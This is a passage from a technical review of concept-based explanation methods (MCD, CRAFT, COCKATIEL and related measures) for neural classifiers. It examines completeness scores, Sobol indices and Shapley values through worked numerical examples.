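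Stability is desirable but doesn't show that the concepts are right. K-means was the most stable method in the ResNet-50 comparison, yet it allows only one concept per vector. Instability can also be harmless. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that two runs may describe the same curved structure with different, equally good sets of directions.

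They found such structures in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, where weekdays, colours, temperatures and ages formed smooth curves or surfaces. When they moved activations gradually from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday", the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape. They then trained five types of sparse autoencoder on the same layer. All five represented a curve with many overlapping directions, each active on part of the curve, rather than with a small, fixed group. The autoencoders needed far more directions than the curve had dimensions.

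This supports the argument for MCD that single directions break up concepts. A plane also avoids the ambiguity between runs, because any two independent directions within it define the same plane. But the evidence is indirect, because Bhalla and colleagues studied a language model and didn't test MCD.

Subspaces also describe curves imperfectly. A plane that contains the weekday circle also contains its centre, which corresponds to no day. A curved manifold, as in *Beyond Scalars*, could exclude the centre.

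Linearity can fail even without curvature if weak and strong activations along the same direction mean different things. CRAFT would treat them as different amounts of one concept, and MCD would put them in the same subspace. Hindupur and colleagues tested this with clusters of points at different distances from the origin. Two standard autoencoders never scored above 0.5 out of 1 on a cluster that no straight line could separate from the rest. Their own design, which measures distances to reference points, reached 1. However, they designed it for such clusters and considered only concepts that never occur together, whereas CRAFT looks for overlapping parts.

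How much these failures matter depends on the layer. Just before a linear head, a logit depends on the activation vector a only through v·a, so only a curve's projection onto v affects the logit. In earlier layers, and throughout most of a language model, later non-linear steps can make the output depend on the curve's full shape, so a linear concept found there could leave out part of what the network uses.

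## What completeness means and what it guarantees

An explanation is incomplete if it leaves out something the network uses. Researchers have given the word "complete" three different meanings, and a set of concepts can satisfy one and fail another:

- The concepts' contributions add up to the logit. This is MCD's completeness relation.
- The concepts hold enough information to recover the classifier's accuracy. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed this meaning.
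- The concepts reproduce the activations. NMF works towards this by making the residual small.

Neither CRAFT nor COCKATIEL guarantees completeness. Fel and colleagues argue only that a small reconstruction error makes CRAFT's concepts mostly relevant, and Jourdan and colleagues make nearly the same argument for COCKATIEL. Grobrugge, who later modified MCD, considers the lack of a completeness relation a weakness of CRAFT. How serious this weakness is depends on what the relation guarantees.

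### From the activations to the logit

MCD splits an activation vector into one component per concept and one component in the orthogonal complement:

a = a₁ + … + aₙ + a⊥

If the head is linear, multiplying both sides by the class weight vector v gives

z − b = v·a₁ + … + v·aₙ + v·a⊥

Each term v·aₗ is a concept's local relevance, or how much the concept raises or lowers this logit for this input. The derivation requires no approximation or retraining and leaves out only the bias b, which is the same for every input.

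The same equation holds at each position of the 7 × 7 grid before pooling. Averaging a concept's relevance over the 49 positions gives its local relevance for the whole image. MCD therefore divides the heatmap that Zhou and colleagues obtained from the linear head into one map for each concept and one for the complement, which together add up to the original heatmap.

Vielhaben and colleagues demonstrate this on a photograph of a police van. The classifier is the ResNet-50 with improved training, which they call ResNet50v2, and MCD uses five concepts. With the tentative names from the section on MCD, the sum is

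z − b = windows or livery + livery + blue lights + building + tyres + complement

All five concept terms are positive, and the first two are by far the largest. The complement is negative and brings the total down to z − b, so an analyst who ignored it would overestimate the evidence for "police van".

Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the network recognized the van mainly by its windows and livery. The arithmetic supports this if the concepts are named correctly. The "building" concept also contributes positively. If that name is correct too, the network treats part of the surroundings as evidence for a police van, which an auditor would want to know.

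The sum explains one logit, so it doesn't show why the network scored one class above another. A concept might add 3 to both the "police van" and "ambulance" logits, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. To explain that difference, an analyst can replace v with the difference between the two class weight vectors. The contributions then add up to the difference between the logits, apart from the biases.

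### The sum is correct for any subspaces

Suppose the activation vector is (2, 3, 1) and the class weight vector is (2, −1, 1), so that v·a = 2. The concepts in this table are arbitrary directions:

| Concept direction | Concept's component | Concept's relevance | Complement's relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| (0, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) | −2 | 4 | 2 |
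| (1, −1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5, 0) | −1.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| no concept | – | – | 2 | 2 |

The total is always 2 because the complement accounts for whatever the concept does not. Several random subspaces would give the same total, provided they are independent, so the total is not evidence that the concepts were well chosen.

Vielhaben and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that the relation guarantees that MCD's concepts rely on the model's actual reasoning. It guarantees that the parts add up to the logit, whether the concepts are good or bad. Its more modest benefit is that it quantifies the part of the logit outside the concepts, which ACE doesn't do.

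### What the completeness score measures

Since the sum can't fail, the useful question is how much of it goes to the complement. MCD answers this by splitting the class weight vector into a part within the span of the concepts and a part v⊥ in the complement. The two parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem their squared lengths add up to the squared length of v. The completeness score is the share that lies within the span:

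η = 1 − |v⊥|²/|v|²

A score of 1 is a strong guarantee. The whole weight vector then lies within the span, the complement is perpendicular to it, and the complement contributes exactly zero for every possible input. Below 1 the guarantee weakens quickly, because the complement's contribution can be as large as

√(1 − η) · |v| · |a⊥|

The factor √(1 − score) is 0.71 at a completeness score of 0.5, 0.32 at 0.9 and 0.1 at 0.99. Vielhaben and colleagues used a score of 0.5 for the police van and for most of their comparisons between methods.

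The score describes the class weights, not the inputs, so a set of concepts can have a high score and still account for little of a particular logit. For example, if a layer has two channels, class weights (3, 1) and a single concept along the first axis, the score is 9/10. An image with activations (0.1, 5) has a logit of 5.3 before the bias. The complement contributes 5 of this and the concept contributes 0.3, or about 6%.

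The score can also be low when the concepts fully account for the logits. In the chain saw example from the section on CRAFT, the blade (1, 1, 0) and the trunk (0, 1, 1) reproduced all four crops exactly. With class weights (2, −1, 1), they account for the whole logit of every crop. Yet their score is only 0.11, because most of the weight vector's length lies along (1, −1, 1), a direction in which the crops have no activation and which therefore doesn't affect their logits.

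An axis's score also depends on the units of the channels. Suppose a second network is identical to the one with weights (3, 1), except that its second channel has activations ten times smaller and a class weight ten times larger. Each image gets the same logit from both networks, but with weights (3, 10) the score of the first axis falls from 0.9 to 0.08.

One remedy is to measure the complement's contribution on real images. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines errors of this kind, which average the difference between two predictions over a set of inputs. Kůr and colleagues say these errors complement MCD's score. For MCD, the simplest version would report the typical size of v·a⊥ over the test images next to the typical size of the logit. In the two-channel example, this would reveal the problem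 if images like (0.1, 5) were common.

### Fewer concepts or fewer dimensions?

Vielhaben and colleagues also use the score to judge how concise an explanation is. For each method, they count the concepts it needs to reach a score of 0.5 on ResNet50v2 and average the counts over ten ImageNet classes. The first two numerical columns below are theirs. The third is the product of their averages, so it is approximate. The last is the average score that random subspaces of that size would get in a layer of 2,048 dimensions, which equals their share of the layer's dimensions.

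| Method | Concepts | Dimensions per concept | Total dimensions | Score of a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCD-SSC | 4.8 | 44.2 | 212 | 0.10 |
| MCD-kmeans | 2.7 | 74.7 | 202 | 0.10 |
| ICE/MCD-PCA | 146.7 | 1 | 147 | 0.07 |

All three methods do far better than chance, so their concepts do line up with the class weights. Vielhaben and colleagues emphasize that ICE needs 30 times as many concepts as MCD, and conclude that its explanations aren't concise. But ICE needs about 30% fewer dimensions. Measured by how much of the activation space an explanation has to use, ICE is the more economical method. (As before, "ICE" here is the version based on PCA, so the figures don't apply to NMF.)

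For someone reading the explanation, the number of concepts seems more important. Each concept comes with a map and a set of prototypes, and a person can study five of these but not 147. Having fewer concepts helps only if each one is coherent. If a 44-dimensional subspace combines several unrelated patterns, counting it as one concept understates how many patterns the reader has to understand.

Vielhaben and colleagues warn that a method could cover most of the space with a single concept just by giving that concept more dimensions, so they also report the concepts' dimensions and the angles between concepts. They rate MCD-SSC above MCD-kmeans even though MCD-kmeans needs fewer concepts.

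The completeness score depends only on the combined span of all the concepts, so it can't distinguish between different ways of dividing that span into concepts. For example, the rotated subspaces of MCD-SSC-ortho have the same combined span as those of MCD-SSC, so it also needs 4.8 concepts of 44.2 dimensions, although most of these concepts are hardly active.

The direction of the class weight vector, used as a single one-dimensional concept, is concise and has a completeness score of 1. Its relevance is the entire logit apart from the bias, and its relevance map is the heatmap of Zhou and colleagues, which concept discovery was meant to improve on. Conciseness and a high score are therefore useful only when the concepts also separate different kinds of evidence.

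### Comparing networks by their scores

In the "beach wagon" comparison from the section on MCD, each of the three networks had five concepts, but their completeness scores differed:

| Network | Completeness score, beach wagon | Accuracy on the ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| ResNet50v2 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Swin transformer | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The difference between the two ResNets extends beyond beach wagons. Averaged over the ten classes, ResNet50v2 scored lower with 30 concepts than ResNet50 did with three. Smaller concepts don't explain this, because with the same number of concepts, the two networks' concepts had roughly the same total number of dimensions. Vielhaben and colleagues take the low score as a sign that ResNet50v2 has a richer feature space. They mention that it was trained with a multi-label loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

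Their interpretation is possible, but the score could be low for other reasons. The concepts come from images of one class, while the weight vector also has to keep the logit low for images of all the other classes. Some of the vector's length may therefore lie in directions that penalize features of other classes, such as a hummingbird's beak. Images of beach wagons rarely activate these directions, so concepts found in those images would miss them. If the new training procedure strengthened these penalties, the score would fall even if the network represented beach wagons no more richly than before. The scale of the channels may also differ between the networks. Measuring the complement's contribution on images of beach wagons would help distinguish these explanations.

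Swin's score is hard to compare with the others because its last layer has only 768 dimensions. If its five concepts had 44 dimensions each, a random subspace of the same total size would score about 0.29, compared with 0.11 in a ResNet-50. It would be fairer to compare how far each model's score exceeds the random score for that model.

### Recovering the accuracy instead

Yeh and colleagues define completeness by what a classifier can still do when it receives nothing but the concepts. Their procedure has three steps:

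1. Multiply the activations of each part of the input by each concept direction, and set values below a threshold to zero. The results are the concept scores.
2. Train a small network, with two layers and 500 hidden units, to turn the concept scores back into activations.
3. Pass these activations to the original head and measure its accuracy.

The Yeh score compares this accuracy with that of the original classifier, after subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from both:

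(accuracy from concepts − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

A completeness score of 0 means that predictions from the concepts are no more accurate than guessing, and 1 means that they are as accurate as the original model's. For a convolutional network that classified IMDB film reviews with an accuracy of 0.9, four concepts reached a score of 0.97. With two equally common classes, this corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.89.

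Unlike MCD's relation, this measure can detect when concepts work only in combination. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of concepts is present and 0 otherwise. Each concept is present with probability one half, independently of the others. If there are ten concepts and an analyst finds nine, both outputs are still equally likely, so the score is 0. It rises to 1 when the analyst finds the tenth. This case doesn't arise in MCD, because the layers before its linear head have already combined any such concepts.

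The measure is limited as a test of an explanation because it checks predictions against the correct labels, not against the model's own outputs. In the film review example, the original network is wrong on about 10% of the reviews and the version based on concepts on about 11%. The two could disagree on anywhere from about 1% of the reviews, if their mistakes overlap as much as possible, to about 21%, if they don't overlap at all. Someone who wants to know why the network misjudged a particular review can't tell from a score of 0.97 whether the concepts reproduce the mistake.

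Kůr and colleagues avoid this by comparing outputs directly. They define model completeness error as the smallest difference from the original model's outputs that any new head could achieve given only the concepts.

A second concern is that the small network Yeh and colleagues train in step 2 could make up for poor concepts by doing some of the classification itself. Evidence from another setting suggests that this effect may be small. When Kůr and colleagues fitted new heads to the concepts of a ResNet-50, the error was at most 9% lower than when they rebuilt the activations and used the original head. However, Kůr and colleagues fixed the concepts first, whereas Yeh and colleagues train the concepts and the small network together, so the two can adapt to each other more.

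High accuracy is also easier to reach with few classes. With two classes, one number, the difference between the two logits, is enough to recover every prediction. Four concepts that recover the sentiment of a review may therefore omit most of what the network represents about the film. Yeh and colleagues also classified 50 kinds of animals, a task for which the concepts must carry much more information, and kept 53 concepts after removing near-duplicates.

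### What a factorization leaves out

Because the NMF objective ignores the head, two equally large errors in the activations can affect the logit very differently. Suppose that an image has activations (2, 1, 1) and that the concept bank rebuilds them as (2, 1, 0). With class weights (1, 1, −3), the original logit before the bias is

2 + 1 − 3 = 0

and the rebuilt one is

2 + 1 − 0 = 3

The bank's reconstruction omits the only evidence against the class. If the bank had instead reconstructed the vector as (1, 1, 1), the squared error would also have been 1, but the logit would have changed only from 0 to −1.

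The example is close to the worst case. Kůr and colleagues prove a general limit, which for one logit and a linear head takes the form

error in the logit ≤ |v| × error in the activations

Here the length of v is 3.3 and the error in the activations is 1, so the logit could have changed by at most 3.3. The inequality gives CRAFT and COCKATIEL a guarantee that their developers didn't claim. If the reconstruction is good and the class weights aren't large, the rebuilt logit must be close to the original, and it equals the original if the reconstruction is exact.

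In practice the errors are smaller than the limit but not negligible. Kůr and colleagues tested five extraction methods, including NMF, on a ResNet-50 with 5, 25 and 50 concepts. For each of three random seeds, they drew 25,000 ImageNet images, fitted the concepts on half of them and measured errors on the other half. Just before the final layer, the error over all 1,000 logits was about a quarter of the limit, almost regardless of the method. They attribute this to the fact that most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that have little effect on the head's output.

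Even so, the rebuilt logit of the predicted class was typically off by about 6. If only that logit were wrong, the ratio of the predicted class's probability to any other class's would change by a factor of about 400, though errors in the other logits may partly cancel this. CRAFT's error is probably smaller, because Kůr and colleagues fitted one set of at most 50 concepts to all of ImageNet, while CRAFT fits 25 to a single class.

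### The residual as an extra term

The loss matters less if an analyst keeps the residual r as an extra term, as in ICE's formula for the logit. For one input and a linear head:

z − b = Σ uₖ(v·wₖ) + v·r

This sum has the same form as MCD's, with v·r replacing the complement's relevance. In the example with activations (2, 1, 1), the concepts contribute 3 and the residual contributes −3, giving the correct total of 0. The equation applies to CRAFT when the user splits the network just before its final linear layer, and to COCKATIEL in its published form.

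Kůr and colleagues reach the same result from the other direction. They show that MCD's relation is a special case of exact reconstruction with a linear head, and is exact only because MCD counts the complement as a component. MCD includes this remainder in its explanation, while CRAFT and COCKATIEL drop it and explain the rebuilt prediction. They could include it with one extra multiplication, so the completeness relation is not a real difference between MCD and the NMF methods.

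A smaller difference is that an NMF residual need not be perpendicular to every concept, as MCD's complement is. In the section on CRAFT, for example, NMF rebuilt the activation vector (3, 0, 0) as 1.5 blades, or (1.5, 1.5, 0), which leaves a residual of (1.5, −1.5, 0). If the class weight vector is (0, 1, 1), the trunk's direction, it lies within the span of the two concepts, so MCD's score for them is 1. But the residual still contributes −1.5 to the logit, which cancels the blade's contribution of 1.5 and leaves 0 before the bias.

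If MCD used the same two lines as concepts, its complement would contribute nothing. The blade would contribute 2 and the trunk −2, because MCD allows a negative amount of trunk. So a completeness score of 1 rules out a contribution from the remainder in MCD but not in NMF. For CRAFT and COCKATIEL, an analyst has to calculate v·r for each input, which is easy. A large value is a warning that the concepts don't explain that prediction.

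### When the head is not linear

All these sums depend on a linear head. CRAFT also works at earlier layers, for example when it splits a broad concept into sub-concepts. Several non-linear steps then lie between the concepts and the logit. Adding the residual, or MCD's complement, still restores the activations exactly, so the rest of the network produces the original logit, but the logit no longer splits naturally into one contribution per concept.

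If a head outputs max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 1), where u₁ and u₂ are the amounts of two concepts, its output is 1 when both amounts are 1. Adding either concept alone to an empty input leaves the output at 0, so contributions measured by insertion add up to 0. Removing either concept from the full input lowers the output by 1, so contributions measured by removal add up to 2. Neither total equals the actual output of 1, because each concept's effect depends on the other.

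With a linear head, the insertion and removal rules always agree, and so does a third rule, which multiplies each coefficient by the gradient of the output. To measure how far the rules diverge when the calculation is non-linear, Kůr and colleagues rebuilt a ResNet-50's activations from the concepts with a small non-linear network. With 50 concepts, the insertion totals differed from the rebuilt logit by up to 3.5, the removal totals by up to 4.5, and the gradient totals by less than 0.1. The gradient rule's error was measured on one kind of non-linear network and could be larger at an earlier layer of a classifier.

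## How each method scores a concept's importance

A pattern can recur in a network's activations without affecting its predictions. Fel and colleagues' *A Holistic Approach* gives the example of a photograph of a St Bernard, where a "grass" concept may help to describe the activations but the network may recognise the dog without it. CRAFT, COCKATIEL and MCD therefore score each concept's importance after finding it.

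MCD scores a concept by its contribution to the logit. CRAFT and COCKATIEL weaken concepts at random and measure how much the output varies. With a linear head, an analyst can calculate the CRAFT and COCKATIEL score directly from the contributions that MCD uses.

### The total Sobol index

For an input with coefficients u, CRAFT and COCKATIEL estimate importance in four steps:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each concept, independently of the others. These numbers are the masks.
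2. Multiply each coefficient by its mask. A mask of 0 removes the concept and a mask of 1 leaves it unchanged.
3. Turn the weakened coefficients back into activations with the concept bank, and run the head on them.
4. Repeat with new masks, and work out how much of the variance in the output involves each concept.

With Y for the output and mₖ for the mask of concept k, the total Sobol index is

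Sₖ = E[V(Y | all masks except mₖ)] / V(Y)

where V is the variance and E the average. To read the numerator, fix every mask except mₖ and let mₖ vary. The variance that remains must come from concept k. The index averages this variance over all settings of the other masks and divides it by the output's total variance. A concept that the head doesn't use scores 0.

A concept's total index includes its interactions with other concepts. The variance of the output, V(Y), splits into one part for each concept acting alone, one for each pair, and so on up to one for all the concepts together. These parts add up to V(Y) because the masks are independent. A concept's total index is the share of V(Y) that comes from all the parts that include it. With 25 concepts there are about 34 million parts, but the definition gives the total index without computing them separately.

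Suppose the output is simply the product of two masks, m₁m₂. Its variance is 7/144, which splits as follows:

| Part of the output | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 alone | 3/144 | 3/7 |
| Concept 2 alone | 3/144 | 3/7 |
| Interaction of the two | 1/144 | 1/7 |

Each concept's total index is 3/7 + 1/7 = 4/7. The definition gives the same answer. With m₂ fixed, varying m₁ produces a variance of m₂²/12, which averages 4/144 over all values of m₂, or 4/7 of the total variance.

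The two indices add up to 8/7 because each includes the interaction. Total Sobol indices are therefore percentages of a whole only if the concepts do not interact.

### Estimating the index

CRAFT (Fel et al.) and COCKATIEL (Jourdan et al.) both use the Jansen estimator. It relies on the fact that the variance of a random quantity equals half the average squared difference between two independent draws of it.

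The estimator starts from two tables of masks, P and Q, each with N rows and one column per concept. For concept k, it replaces column k of P with column k of Q and leaves the other columns alone. It then compares the outputs before and after the replacement:

Sₖ ≈ Σ (Y before − Y after)² / (2N·V(Y))

The sum runs over the N rows. In the product example, a row of P might be (0.8, 0.5), which gives an output of 0.4. If we replace the first mask value, 0.8, with 0.2 from Q, the output falls to 0.1, and half the squared difference is 0.045. Over many rows, the average of these values approaches 4/144, or about 0.028.

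The head must run once for each row of P and once for each combination of a row and a concept, so r concepts require N(r + 1) runs. *A Holistic Approach* sets N to 32. With CRAFT's 25 concepts, that means 832 runs per input, or 864 if the software also evaluates Q.

This takes little compute when the head is one linear layer. For a ResNet-50, all 832 runs together take about 1% of the arithmetic of one pass through the encoder. If the user splits the network halfway instead, each run recomputes half the network, and the calculation takes as much compute as about 400 full passes per image.

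Both papers also replace ordinary random numbers with a quasi-random sequence, which spreads the masks more evenly over their range. Jourdan and colleagues say this makes the estimate converge faster and more stably. With ordinary random masks, a linear head and a sample of only 32 rows, the numerator of each index would have a standard error of about 21%, so two concepts of similar importance could easily be ranked in the wrong order.

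### MCD's local and global relevance

MCD doesn't need sampling. For one input, a concept's local relevance is v·aₗ, its signed contribution to the logit. For a whole class, MCD splits the class weight vector v in the same way as it splits an activation vector:

v = v₁ + … + vₙ + v⊥

The global relevance of concept l is |vₗ|/|v|, the length of the concept's part of the vector divided by the length of the whole vector. In the police van example, the windows or livery concept was the most relevant for both the photograph and the class.

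If the concepts are perpendicular, the squares of their global relevances sum to the completeness score, by Pythagoras' theorem. Vielhaben and colleagues mistakenly state that the relevances themselves do. For example, with class weights (3, 4) and one concept along each axis, the two concepts cover the whole vector, so the completeness score is 1. Their global relevances are 3/5 = 0.6 and 4/5 = 0.8, which sum to 1.4, while the squares, 0.36 and 0.64, sum to 1. The error doesn't change the ranking, but only the squared relevances give each concept's share of the score.

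Standard MCD allows concepts at any angle, and there the global relevance has a more serious problem. In the chain saw example, the blade is (1, 1, 0), the trunk is (0, 1, 1) and the class weight vector is (2, −1, 1). MCD would write the weight vector as

v = ⅔(1, 1, 0) − ⅓(0, 1, 1) + (4/3)(1, −1, 1)

where the last term is the complement. The blade's global relevance is 0.38 and the trunk's is 0.19. Yet v·(0, 1, 1) = 0, so the trunk's local relevance is zero in every possible picture. It has half the blade's global relevance and no effect on the logit.

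Conversely, a concept can have zero global relevance and still affect the logit. If the class weight vector v were (1, 1, 0), it would lie entirely along the blade, and the trunk's global relevance would be 0. But v·(0, 1, 1) would be 1, so every unit of trunk would raise the logit by 1.

The two scores disagree because vₗ is only concept l's part of the weight vector v, while the local relevance multiplies the concept's activation component by all of v. The other parts of v affect this product unless the concepts are perpendicular.

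Vielhaben and colleagues derive upper and lower limits on |v|² from the lengths |vₗ| and the angles between subspaces, and they argue that the lengths remain informative if the angles are known. But knowing that the blade and trunk meet at 60 degrees doesn't correct either of the trunk's scores. A safer way to score concepts for a class would be to project v perpendicularly onto each concept separately and take the length of the projection, which is zero exactly when the concept can't affect the logit.

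Forcing the concepts to be perpendicular would also remove the disagreement, but it would probably distort the importance scores. For a photograph of a golden retriever, four of the five standard MCD concepts had notable local relevance, compared with only one in each of the two variants with perpendicular concepts. The first concept probably absorbs whatever it shares with the others, which makes it look more important and the others look less important.

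### The link between the two scores

With a linear head and the logit as output, the total Sobol index has a short formula. Write cₖ for the contribution of concept k:

cₖ = uₖ(v·wₖ)

The masks multiply the contributions, so the output is

Y = m₁c₁ + … + mᵣcᵣ + a constant

The constant contains the bias. It can also include the residual's contribution, which the masks don't change. A random number spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, and the variances of independent terms add up:

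V(Y) = (c₁² + … + cᵣ²)/12

If only mₖ varies, the variance is cₖ²/12 whatever the other masks are. Dividing one by the other gives

Sₖ = cₖ² / (c₁² + … + cᵣ²)

The index is the concept's squared contribution as a share of all the squared contributions. There are no interactions, so the indices sum to 1. For four concepts with contributions of 4, 2, −2 and 0.5, the results are:

| Contribution | Share of the total size | Total Sobol index |
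|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| −2 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

For a one-dimensional concept, cₖ is also MCD's local relevance, so the two scores give the same ranking by size when the concepts and coefficients are the same.

However, the Sobol index doesn't show the sign of a concept's effect. The second and third concepts have the same index, although one supports the class and the other counts against it. An auditor who sees that "vegetation" matters to "chain saw" can't tell from the index whether trees make the network more or less likely to predict that class.

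Squaring also exaggerates differences in size. The first contribution is 8 times the last, but its index is 64 times as large. This matters to anyone who uses the index to decide which concepts to look at, as Jourdan and colleagues did when they picked the three most important of RoBERTa's 20 concepts for each class. If three concepts contributed 3 each to a logit and the other 17 contributed 0.5 each, the top three would supply about half of the logit. Their Sobol indices would add up to 0.86, however, so the other 17 would look less important than they are.

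COCKATIEL's published RoBERTa has only a linear layer after the factorized activations, so if the chosen output is a logit, an exact formula can replace the sampling. *A Holistic Approach* states that all the importance scores it considers have such a formula at this layer. Its appendix derives the formula for seven of them, though not for the Sobol index. One of the seven, VarGrad, shows that scores based on variance can fail here. It adds a little noise to the coefficients and measures how much the gradient varies, but the gradient of a linear function is constant, so every concept scores zero.

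### Earlier layers and probabilities

The formula fails if the head isn't linear. For example, with the head from the section on completeness, which outputs max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 1), and both coefficients equal to 1, each concept has a total Sobol index of 0.6, a third of which comes from their interaction. No single contribution per concept could reproduce this figure. The total index is best suited to cases like this because it tests the concepts in many combinations instead of one at a time.

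Probabilities cause a different problem, even at the last layer. If the only classes are "police van" and "ambulance", a concept that raises both logits equally has a positive Sobol index for the police van logit but an index of zero for the police van probability. A concept that lowers only the ambulance logit has an index of zero for the police van logit but a positive index for the police van probability.

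Logits aren't a perfect choice either. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class leaves all the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it changes v and therefore the importance of every concept. Scoring the difference between two classes' logits removes this ambiguity.

With either output, the index is a share of the variance V(Y) and does not show how large that variance was. If the masks only moved a probability between 0.998 and 0.999, the top concept could still score close to 1. Reporting V(Y) next to the indices would show when this happens.

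### Objections to the scores

**The baseline.** Both papers' masks scale a coefficient towards zero. In the CRAFT paper's derivation, Fel and colleagues write the general form as

mₖuₖ + (1 − mₖ)μ

where μ is a baseline value, and then set μ to zero. The choice matters for concepts that nearly every image of a class contains. If a dog's head has a coefficient of 3 in every photograph and each unit adds 1 to the logit, its contribution is 3 with a baseline of zero. With the class average as the baseline it is 0, since no photograph differs from the average.

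Zero is a sensible baseline for finding out what a logit consists of, though the average would be better for explaining why one dog scored higher than another. Like CRAFT, MCD uses a zero baseline, but implicitly: a concept's local relevance is the amount by which the logit would fall if the concept's component were zero.

On average, the masks halve every concept at once, which may also produce activations unlike those from any real photograph. This does no harm at the last layer, because a linear head responds to such activations in the same way as to any others. At an earlier layer, part of the measured variance could come from network behaviour that never occurs on real images.

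**Concepts that occur together.** The masks used to compute Sobol indices vary independently even if the concepts don't. Suppose two concepts always appear together in equal amounts, and one adds 3 to the logit while the other subtracts 3. Together they never change the logit of a real image. If there were no other concepts, each would still have a Sobol index of 0.5, so both would seem crucial. MCD's local relevances would be 3 and −3, which at least shows that they cancel.

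Fel and colleagues could reply that they are studying the head, not the photographs, and that the head would respond if one of the two concepts appeared alone. This matters to an engineer who expects new kinds of images, but the objection holds for explaining decisions on familiar images.

MCD's global relevance depends only on the class weights and the concepts' directions, not on how often a concept appears. A concept that makes up a large part of the weight vector gets a high score even if it appears in only one image in a thousand. Averaging the size of each concept's local relevance over many images would take frequency into account.

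The Sobol index does depend on the coefficients, so a concept absent from an image scores zero there. But averaging the indices over a class gives every image equal weight, however little its output varies. Suppose two concepts contribute 10 and 1 to one image's logit, and 0 and 1 to another's. Their indices are 0.99 and 0.01 for the first image and 0 and 1 for the second. Both averages are about 0.5, although the first concept contributes five times as much overall.

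In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues suggest keeping frequency separate from importance. They score the concepts for each image, then compute each concept's prevalence and reliability across the class. Prevalence is how often the concept is the most important one in an image, and reliability is the network's accuracy on those images.

For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. "Pile of round, yellow objects" was much less reliable, since the network was right only 40% of the time when that concept was the most important. The scores for single images also helped explain why the network classified an orange as a lemon (its peel) and a cathedral roof as a lemon (it was shaped like a lemon wedge).

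A single score for the class would have hidden these differences. But low reliability doesn't prove that a concept causes the errors, because piles of fruit may simply be harder to classify.

Fel and colleagues introduced the Sobol index partly to avoid the noise in TCAV's gradients. Noise is a reasonable concern at early layers, but the gradient just before a linear head has none, while a sampled Sobol index still has some sampling error.

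TCAV's main weakness at that layer is that it leaves out the coefficient, so a concept that is barely present gets the same score as one that fills the image. Multiplying the gradient by the coefficient fixes this and gives cₖ.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a payoff among the players who produced it. A concept's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that concept is added, taken over every possible order of adding the concepts one at a time.

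If the output is the product of two concepts' coefficients, both equal to 1, it stays at 0 until the second concept is added, then rises to 1. Each concept is added second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½. Unlike total Sobol indices, Shapley values always add up to the total change in the output and can be negative.

ConceptSHAP, which Yeh and colleagues introduced with their completeness measure, divides up the completeness score instead of a logit. A concept's value is the average improvement in the score from adding it to the others. In their example of a model that checks whether an odd number of its ten concepts is present, the score stays at 0 until all ten are included, so each gets 1/10.

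The main drawback is that an exact calculation has to evaluate every subset of the concepts, or about 34 million subsets for 25 concepts. As Posada-Moreno, Müller and colleagues (2023) note in *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0*, ConceptSHAP therefore approximates the values by random sampling. They also found other scores too slow for industrial inspection. ECLAD, an earlier method they were adapting, evaluates the whole network once per concept and class for each image. With 25 concepts and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that would be 25,000 evaluations per image.

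The replacement needs only one evaluation per image, which makes the score practical for large datasets. It first reduces all the logits to a single number based on their pairwise differences. That number alone can't show which class a concept supports.

A linear head makes this computation unnecessary. Adding a concept changes the logit by the same amount in every order, so that amount is the concept's Shapley value. Vielhaben and colleagues say in a footnote that MCD's local relevances satisfy the usual Shapley axioms. One axiom requires the values to add up to the total, and another gives zero to any concept that never changes the logit.

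Satisfying the axioms, like satisfying the completeness relation, is not evidence that the concepts are good. NMF contributions also satisfy the axioms if the residual counts as an extra player. The footnote covers only local relevance. Global relevance, which is MCD's score for a class, violates the second axiom, because the trunk in the chain saw example never changes the logit but still has a global relevance of 0.19.

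Shapley's rule can also divide a variance. It splits each interaction equally among the concepts involved, so the two masks in the product example would each get 3/7 + 1/14 = 1/2, and the shares would sum to 1. The CRAFT paper cites work that extends these shares, called Shapley effects, to correlated inputs, which would address the objection about concepts that occur together.

### Which scores are provably optimal?

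In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues point out that any technique for scoring pixels can also score concept coefficients. They adapt seven such techniques and ask which does best on three tests. Concept deletion removes concepts one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, and the logit should fall quickly if the ranking is good. Concept insertion adds them in the same order, and the logit should rise quickly. μFidelity removes random groups of concepts and measures the correlation between the drop in the logit and the sum of the group's scores.

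Their two theorems apply only to the penultimate layer, where the head is linear:

- A score is optimal for deletion and insertion if it ranks the concepts by signed contribution, from the most positive to the most negative.
- A score is optimal for μFidelity, with a correlation of 1, if it equals the contribution multiplied by a positive constant, plus any other constant.

Four of the techniques meet both conditions:

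| Technique | How it scores a concept | Result for a linear head |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient Input | Coefficient times gradient | cₖ |
| Occlusion | Drop in the output when the concept is removed | cₖ |
| Integrated Gradients | Coefficient times the average gradient on the way up from zero | cₖ |
| RISE | Average output over random masks that keep the concept | ½cₖ plus a constant |

Integrated Gradients should give cₖ, not the ½cₖ stated in the paper's appendix, because the average of a constant gradient is the gradient itself. The error doesn't affect the theorems, because halving every score changes neither the ranking nor the correlation.

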